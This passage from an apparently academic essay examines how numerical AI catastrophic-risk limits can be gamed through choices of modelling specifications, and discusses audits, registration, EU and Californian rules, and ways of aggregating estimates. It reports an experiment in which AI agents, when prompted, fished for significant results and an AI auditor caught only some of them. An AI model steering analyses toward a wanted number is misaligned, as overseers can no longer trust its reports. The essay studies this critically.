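An experiment can test intent more directly, because the experimenter sets the analyst's goal. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, and left the other choices to them. Two of the three hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players and that AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third concerned television news and political views.

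The experiment used four language models and five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for supporting specifications within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to fish for significance. A separate AI auditor read the record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303.

The instructions had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from the sceptical version to the one that encouraged fishing, by 34 percentage points for the question on television news and by 66 for the one on programmers. The choice of model also shifted the conclusions, substantially for the referees and programmers and less for television news. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Bertran and colleagues note that,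 similarly, earlier studies of human analysts found no strong association between the analysts' prior beliefs and their results.

An optimistic risk analyst may be less of a problem than one whose manager has asked for a number under the limit. Both might believe the model is safe, but the second has a reason to keep trying specifications until one gives that number.

The auditor rejected between 21% and 23% of runs under the first three sets of instructions, and 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between the instructions but did not close it. An auditor can reject a method that is wrong, but has no grounds to reject a sound specification just because the analyst chose it for its result. The auditor was also one of the four models that produced the analyses, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did.

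The experiment didn't involve risk estimates, and its agents worked with real data. A risk analyst with little data has at least as much freedom, so steering the result should be no harder. Searching through alternative analyses also takes much less work now, because an agent can produce dozens of defensible ones from a single request, whereas an analyst once had to write the code for each.

### Ways to game a published curve

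A developer that must publish the whole curve instead of one number can still influence the curve by choosing which options to list. To defend the 0.00054, it could list only the assumption that the steps are independent, or it could keep the original options and add two that are nearly the same as independence, with success probabilities of 0.00011 and 0.00012.

| List of options | Results under the limit | Rank of 0.00054 from the bottom | Fewest changes that push 0.00054 over the limit |
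|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 of 81 (38%) | 27th of 81 | 1 |
| Only independent steps | 25 of 27 (93%) | 24th of 27 | 1 |
| Two near-copies of independence added | 81 of 135 (60%) | 73rd of 135 | 1 |

The shorter list makes the reported number look cautious, since 23 of the 27 results are lower. Padding the list moves the same number from the lowest third to just above the middle. Neither trick changes the attackers or the model. The number of changes needed to cross the limit stays at one in every row, so it is harder to manipulate with near-copies than the share or the rank. But a single indefensible option can create a crossing that no sound specification would give.

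If a developer narrowed the list further, to analyses that treat the steps as independent and use rival models as the baseline, nine results would remain, all under the limit. They would still differ by a factor of 68, so the curve would look like an honest report of large uncertainty.

A developer with no preferred number can also pad the list of options. It can add weak options at both ends until the curve is so wide that every estimate looks arbitrary, then argue that no estimate could justify delaying a release. Opponents of a release can pad the list too, with options that push results over the limit. The remedy is to defend each option separately, as described earlier, and to show the curve without the disputed ones.

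None of the three tests can detect a change in the quantity that the curve measures. With six scenarios, the geometric mean, linked pairs of steps and a baseline of rival models, the total is 0.0017 attacks a year, which is over the limit. Each scenario alone contributes 0.00029, so a developer that compared the scenarios with the limit one at a time would pass all six. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to judge risks individually, and often omit or don't explain the method for combining them. Raising the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe would similarly lower the number that is compared with the limit.

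A developer that sets its own limit can also raise the limit instead of changing the estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their systems approach danger. Those pledges were not numerical limits, but these changes show that companies revise safety commitments when competition makes them harder to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

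### Registration, outside analysts and open code

Registering the list of options in advance works well for experiments because nobody can know the result before the data exist. A risk analyst, however, can run the whole grid in private with provisional inputs, find the list that gives the lowest results and register it the next day. The registration date is therefore little evidence that the list wasn't picked for its results, unless some of the inputs arrive later and from someone else. For example, an outside body could collect the experts' estimates, or independent evaluators could supply the test scores. Registration reveals little confidential information, because the list can name each option without giving its value.

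The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a limited form of registration. Developers must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this prevents them from adjusting it just before a decision to release. The requirement doesn't fix the choices behind the risk estimate. A developer can also confirm its first framework up to four weeks after notifying the Commission, as long as it does so at least two weeks before releasing the model. By then it may have seen many of the test results. Later updates must include a log of how and why the framework changed, which at least makes a convenient change visible.

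Using outside analysts removes the developer's direct control over the choices only if the developer doesn't control the analysts. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block negative findings. If analysts' choices varied as much as random picks from the grid, a developer that commissioned five analyses and published the lowest estimate would have the same 92% chance of reporting a number under the limit as one that tried five specifications itself. Proposed protections include pooled funding, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. For risk estimates, requiring developers to publish every analysis they commission would matter as much as any of these.

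Outside analysis can also require deep access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that assessors who see only a model's outputs may miss risks, while access to its inner workings raises fears of theft and misuse. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including any written reasoning the models produce. Models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt. Developers may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access helps evaluators check what a model can do, which is one input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't let them see the discarded scenario lists or the experts' answers.

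Publishing the code and inputs helps readers most, because anyone can then change a choice and see whether the result crosses the limit. Bertran and colleagues showed how such a check might work by giving AI agents one human team's written specification from an earlier study of red cards and letting them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices made little difference to the result in that case. Bertran and colleagues also want analysts to publish the exact instructions they gave to any AI system, so that readers could see any request to find a low number.

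The drawback of publishing a risk model is greatest for dangerous subjects, because attackers could use a detailed model to find the same bottlenecks as defenders. SaferAI has published models of cyberattacks with their estimates, so openness is possible in some fields, but a comparable model of a biological attack would be much more sensitive.

A regulator or auditor could instead receive the inputs in confidence, run the three tests and publish only the answers. They could report that 31 of 81 results pass, that one change crosses the limit and that the reported number ranks 27th without revealing anything about how to carry out an attack. If the list of options were registered and someone other than the developer collected the inputs, this would probably achieve most of what full publication could, at a much lower risk. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement about which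 options belonged on the list.

### Current rules and company practice

A numerical limit on catastrophic risk must specify a size of harm and a maximum probability or frequency. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), calls such limits risk thresholds to distinguish them from capability thresholds. Regulators of older technologies have long used risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

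California's SB 53 specifies how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but its definition gives no maximum frequency. The EU's code sets no numerical limit either. It requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may express these estimates in words such as "moderate". Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to them. They also decide which tiers are acceptable.

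The code is stricter about explanations. Before release, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margin and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also include the results of the risk modelling and explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. A developer could comply by carefully defending one estimate, without reporting a range of results under different specifications. The AI Office can't apply any of the three tests to an estimate that consists only of the word "moderate".

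Companies still mostly use capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all the developers it assessed below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, partly because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" had no measurable meaning. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that some of the leading companies' newer frameworks still lacked quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits. It urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones linked to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

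Some companies do set numerical limits, but on test scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one such framework, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark. These limits have the advantage that anyone with access to the test can check them. However, a model that answers 1 in 25 restricted questions meets the biology and chemistry limit regardless of how many people are trying to misuse it.

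Anthropic has gone further towards regular reporting. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has sections on what its risk reports contain, what the company may redact, and how it selects external reviewers and gives them access. A specification curve would fit naturally in these reports. But Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, so the company can revise these arrangements too.

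### The case for and against numeric limits

The freedom to choose a specification is a reason to doubt numeric limits. If five randomly chosen specifications usually include one that passes, a limit may favour the developer that tries the most specifications over one that reports its first result. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a number.

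A wrong estimate of a rare event can also go unnoticed for years. If a developer reported 0.00054 attacks a year and the true rate was 0.13, there would be a 52% chance of seeing no such attack in five years. Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates partly because people can prove them wrong, such as when a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but the yearly figures show no change. This kind of check works for common harms and for attack steps that leave records, but much less well for the catastrophes that limits are meant to prevent.

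A developer that calls a risk "moderate" instead of giving a number has still chosen scenarios, a baseline and assumptions about attackers, but a reader can't vary those choices to see how the rating changes. Capability thresholds also leave room for judgement, because a test result depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company which says certain safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level has already made an estimate without showing it. Numbers also help people find where they disagree, as when the ammonia teams discovered that they had assumed different lengths of pipe.

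How well a numeric limit works depends on what else the rule specifies. In the worked example, a regulator could combine the limit of 0.001 with rules about the baseline and the steps.

| What the rule requires | Specifications left | Under the limit | Chance that five random tries find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the limit | 81 | 31 | 92% |
| A baseline without AI | 27 | 8 | 86% |
| No independent steps | 54 | 6 | 46% |
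| A baseline of rival models and no independent steps | 18 | 6 | 91% |
| A baseline without AI and no independent steps | 18 | 0 | 0% |

Requiring a baseline of a world without AI barely restricts the developer's ability to pick a specification that falls under the limit. If the regulator also bans the assumption that the steps are independent, no specification passes. With rival models as the baseline, the same ban leaves the developer almost as free as before. To avoid picking the result itself, a regulator should ban the assumption only if the evidence shows that the steps share a cause, and should choose the baseline according to what the limit is meant to control.

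In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend a more structured way to develop limits for cyber risk, using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. These networks make the assumed links between steps explicit, so a regulator could specify them instead of leaving each developer to choose.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* suggests using the numerical limit earlier. A company would first decide how much risk to tolerate, then use risk scenarios to work out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Release decisions would depend on tests of the model and its safeguards. Analysts would still have modelling choices to make, but they would make them when setting the thresholds, ideally before anyone knew which model would have to meet them. Developers would have less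 opportunity to adjust the estimate for a particular release, though they could still set lenient thresholds for every release.

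## Deciding when the results fall on both sides of the limit

In the worked example, 31 of the 81 results are under a limit of 0.001 attacks a year and 50 are over it. A regulator that receives this curve still has to approve the model or stop it. It could average the results, require even the high ones to be under the limit, or fix some of the choices by rule. It could also use the results for something other than comparing them with the limit.

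The regulator needs none of these if every result lies on one side of the limit. For example, if the baseline is without AI and the steps are not treated as independent, the 18 remaining results range from 0.0016 to 0.26 attacks a year, a factor of 163, but all are over the limit. The regulator then doesn't have to settle how many scenarios to count or how to pool the experts' estimates, because the model fails either way. The ammonia teams' estimates likewise differed by a factor of 100, but all put the plant over the Dutch limit.

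A narrow spread can cause more trouble than a wide one, as in the first invented case, where results only a factor of 2.1 apart fell on both sides of the limit. The regulator should also check how close the nearest result is to the limit. The lowest of the 18 results is 0.0016, so a missing option that lowered it by 40% would put it below the limit of 0.001 and leave results on both sides.

### Averaging the results

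The arithmetic mean of the 81 results is 0.022 attacks a year, the median is 0.0023 and the geometric mean is 0.0017. The arithmetic mean is much higher because the ten highest results make up three-quarters of the total. All three averages are over the limit of 0.001. With a limit of 0.002, the geometric mean would pass, and with a limit of 0.01, the median would pass too, so which average to use is another modelling choice.

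Earthquake engineers have the same problem. They combine models in a logic tree, where each branch is a modelling option with a weight. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues note that many studies publish the mean, the median and various percentiles. Finland's nuclear regulator requires designers of most plants to use the median estimate of the shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years, according to the research organisation VTT.

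The best argument for averaging is that picking the most plausible model instead can ignore most of the risk. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) contrasts model selection, where the analyst acts as if the most probable structure were certain, with model averaging, where the analyst weights the expected loss under each structure by its probability. Suppose the model with independent steps has a 60% chance of being right and the model with the skilled tenth has a 40% chance. If both use three scenarios, the geometric mean of the experts' answers, and a baseline without AI, the first gives 0.00007 and the second gives 0.017. Selection gives 0.00007, well under the limit, while averaging gives 0.0067, almost seven times the limit.

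It makes no sense to average estimates across the three baselines, because estimates with different baselines measure different things. The arithmetic mean within each baseline is 0.035 attacks a year with nothing subtracted, 0.028 after subtracting the risk without AI, and 0.0035 after subtracting the risk with rival models. A regulator can compare the mean for the relevant baseline with its limit.

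### Where the weights come from

The simplest way for a regulator to set the weights is to ask specialists how likely the steps are to be independent, then divide the remaining weight equally between the other two options. If the other choices keep equal weights, the arithmetic mean falls below 0.001 only when the specialists are at least 97.5% sure of independence, while the geometric mean falls below it at 43%. The regulator therefore still has to choose which average to use.

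Analysts can also weight each model by how well it has predicted events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends considering Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters and epidemiologists use. After each observation, the analyst multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Catastrophes are too rare for this to work well. The highest specification in the grid, 0.33 attacks a year, gives a 4% chance of ten years without an attack. The median gives 98%, and the lowest gives almost 100%. Ten years without an attack would therefore nearly rule out the highest specification but would hardly distinguish the other two, whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The AI model would also be long obsolete by then.

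Insurers face this problem with hurricanes, for which they have far more data. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes how the modelling firm RMS combines 13 models, built much like a multiverse. Some predict landfalls directly from past landfalls, while others first predict storms in the Atlantic and then estimate how many will reach the coast. Some include temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans. The models also differ in whether they treat a quiet period in the 1970s and 1980s as part of a natural cycle that could return or as mainly the result of volcanic particles in the air. RMS publishes an average of the models, weighted by how well each predicts successive five-year periods over the past 50 years.

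The main database contains about 300 storms that hit the US Atlantic coast, about a third of them major hurricanes. At most 120 years of the record are usable, but British regulators require insurers to plan for losses that occur once in 200 years. The model weights also depend on how the analyst scores the predictions, and there are dozens of scoring methods. The widely used Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, is nearly useless for rare events. If nothing happens, a forecast of 0.1% receives a penalty of 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% receives 0.0001, so both look almost perfect. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* concludes that averages are reliable only when the uncertainty is small, the data are sufficient and different scoring rules agree. An estimate of AI catastrophe is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

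Weighting forecasters by their record on easier questions doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted both short-term events and risks to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results of the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting accurate forecasters more heavily would not have favoured either high or low estimates. The median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasters on short-term questions, which is a good reason to consult several people but doesn't show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

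### Requiring the high results to pass

A cautious regulator could approve the model only if the highest result, or a high percentile, is under the limit. The 95th percentile of the grid is 0.13 attacks a year and the highest result is 0.33, so the model would fail by a wide margin.

The case for this rule is strong when mistakes are irreversible. Incomplete scenario lists tend to make estimates too low. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, such lower bounds can help compare safeguards, but enforcing a limit may require upper bounds. Looking at the high end of the curve at least partly compensates for the missing scenarios.

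However, the rule gives a developer a strong incentive to remove pessimistic options from the list. Removing three of the twelve options (linked pairs of steps, the skilled tenth and the arithmetic mean of the experts' answers) lowers the highest result to 0.00017, and all 18 remaining results pass. An opponent of the release has an incentive to add pessimistic options, since one option that gives a result above the limit is enough to block it.

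The rule can also make the limit far stricter than whoever set it intended. For the highest result to pass, every result in the grid would have to fall by a factor of about 330. The median would then be one attack in roughly 140,000 years, compared with the stated limit of one in 1,000 years. If analysts always disagree this much, the rule might block almost every model, including safe ones.

A high percentile is less sensitive to a single extreme result, but one person's view can still determine it. A 1992 standard from the US Department of Energy (DOE) notes that in one major study of earthquake hazard, a single expert's model could dominate the upper percentiles, particularly for sites on rock. In a multiverse analysis, including near-copies of an option can also shift a percentile.

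*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* proposes arranging the estimates in nested sets, from a narrow range that may well be wrong to a wide range that deserves more confidence. The analyst then uses a wider set when the stakes of the decision are higher.

Suppose the limit specifies rival models as the baseline, and the best evidence supports three scenarios, linked pairs of steps, and either the median or the geometric mean of the experts' answers. This narrow set of analyses gives 0.0006 to 0.0009 attacks a year, just under the limit. Adding the arithmetic mean raises the top of the range to 0.0068, and adding the skilled tenth raises it to 0.016. A regulator might accept the narrow set for a small trial it can stop, but require the wider one before a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

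This avoids treating every decision as equally dangerous, but someone still has to decide what each set includes. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley writes that insurers must settle the size of the set before they can decide reasonably. The regulator should settle it before seeing the results, and base the sets on evidence instead of on how many specifications give each answer.

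### Fixing choices by rule

Instead of combining the results, a regulator can require everyone to make some choices in the same way.

| What the regulator fixes | Results left | Range, attacks per year | Spread in orders of magnitude | Under the limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 0.000002 to 0.33 | 5.2 | 31 |
| One attacker in ten is skilled | 27 | 0.00048 to 0.33 | 2.8 | 2 |
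| A baseline of zero (nothing subtracted) | 27 | 0.00002 to 0.33 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 0.0048 to 0.33 | 1.8 | 0 |

Estimates from two developers are easier to compare if both use the same assumptions about attackers, because a difference between the estimates is then more likely to come from the developers' models. But if the steps are in fact independent, both estimates will be 240 times too high, and readers will not be able to tell this from the narrower spread.

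The Netherlands has used this approach for chemical plants for almost two decades. Dutch law forbids houses and schools wherever a person who was always present and unprotected would have more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of dying from an accident at the plant. A comparison in 2001 found that consultants using different software reached significantly different results. The government therefore chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008. A manual prescribes which accident scenarios to model and what equipment failure rates to assume.

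RIVM, the national institute that manages the program, judged the change largely successful. In *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) found that calculations had become much more uniform and disputes between companies and authorities less common. Inspectors could load a company's input files into the same program and find copying errors. A company could still propose another model if it was well documented, demonstrably better for the site and available to competitors. The authorities received only two requests in five years and immediately rejected one for lack of information.

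Uijt de Haag and colleagues also warned that the agreement between results might lead users to think the results were accurate. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) went further in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, criticising the method's robustness as "artificially high". They examined filling stations for liquefied petroleum gas, where a tank can burst and its contents explode. The probability used in the Netherlands for such an explosion was 40 to 140 times lower than the one used in Britain for fixed tanks. They traced the Dutch figure to studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels, and to a later reduction by at least a factor of ten that nobody had properly justified.

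Using fixed values obscured how sensitive the decisions were. At a station where the tanker had no heat-resistant coating, the safety distance was 50 metres. A probability 50% higher would have doubled it to 100 metres, and one ten times higher would have made it 190. Some prescribed values were too optimistic, but the Dutch formula for deaths from heat gave a larger danger zone than two alternatives did.

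Companies also got little credit for making their plants safer, because the manual fixed the failure rates. An AI regulator could avoid this by prescribing the baseline and the pooling rule while letting developers submit evidence about their safeguards.

The rules can be updated, but slowly. *Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (Geertzema, Pompe and Uijt de Haag, 2025) describes the version of Safeti-NL that became compulsory in January 2025. Large experiments with carbon dioxide pipelines had shown that the previous version underestimated concentrations near the ground, so the developers corrected the model. Before the switch, a consultancy studied whether the new results would cause problems for land-use planning. AI models and the ways people misuse them change much faster than ammonia tanks do, so a prescribed method for AI would need more frequent updates. Each update would make new estimates harder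 to compare with old ones.

### Comparing systems and safeguards

A regulator can also compare two systems or safeguards under each specification, which cancels out many of the disputed assumptions. A safeguard that halves the number of attempts beats one that cuts them by a third in all 81 specifications, even though the estimated risk varies across them by a factor of 160,000.

The cancellation is not always complete. Suppose one safeguard halves the number of attempts in every scenario, and another completely blocks the best-known scenario, which is on every list. With one scenario, the second safeguard removes all the risk. With three equally risky scenarios it removes a third, and with six it removes a sixth. The first safeguard is better in 54 specifications and the second in 27. This still helps the regulator, because which safeguard is better depends only on the scenario list, so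 the regulator can choose without resolving the larger dispute about how the steps are related.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats such agreement on ranking as a good sign even when the estimates differ widely, and the ammonia teams showed that it can happen. But a ranking can't show that the better option is safe enough. Halving every result in the grid raises the number under the limit only from 31 to 37. Comparison is most useful for choosing among safeguards once a developer has decided to release a model, or for deciding which of several models needs the most attention.

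### Studying the choice that matters most

If the decision can wait, research may reduce the disagreement. The relation between steps is an obvious subject to study, since it accounts for 68% of the variance in the grid. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) uses the term "structural share" for the part of the variance that comes from rival accounts of how the world works, and lets the analyst weight those accounts. Giving 90% of the weight to the account in which the steps are independent would lower the structural share in the grid to 46%.

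For a decision about a limit, it is more direct to ask how settling each choice would change the number of results that pass.

| Choice settled | Passes with the lowest option | Passes with the middle option | Passes with the highest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 13 of 27 | 11 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Attempts | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Steps | 25 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| Baseline | 15 of 27 | 8 of 27 | 8 of 27 |

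Learning how the steps are related would come close to deciding the case. None of the other choices would do so alone.

Researchers could learn how the steps are related without waiting for a catastrophe. Developers already run trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests checking parts of a risk model against such trials. Suppose 200 people attempt the first two steps of the attack in a safe environment and 20 complete the first. If the steps are independent, about 2 of those 20 should complete the second. About 10 should if one attacker in ten is skilled, and all 20 should if the two steps are a linked pair. The participants would have to vary in skill as much as real attackers do, because a trial that recruited only novices would leave out the skilled tenth and could make the steps look independent.

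The drawback of research is that it takes time. If the developer withholds the model in the meantime, people lose whatever benefits it would bring, and if the developer releases it, people bear the risk that the study was meant to measure. Waiting is easiest to justify when a study is quick and its possible results would lead to different decisions.

### Replacing the limit with capability thresholds

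When estimates span five orders of magnitude, a decision-maker might reasonably use capability thresholds instead of a numeric limit. The best argument for thresholds is that evaluators can test a model before its release but can't observe next year's attacks. A threshold can also trigger stronger safeguards as soon as a model can perform a dangerous task, even if experts never agree on how many criminals will try it.

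The main objection is that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. Murray and colleagues point out that several capabilities might each be of little concern but dangerous together, which separate thresholds would miss. A threshold also can't show whether the safeguards it triggers are strong enough.

A regulator that derives a capability threshold from a risk limit could run the multiverse at several capability levels and set the threshold below the lowest level at which any result crosses the limit. This is the cautious rule again, and it creates the same incentive to remove pessimistic options. Setting the threshold where the median result crosses the limit would allow more capable models, but the median depends on which options the analyst included.
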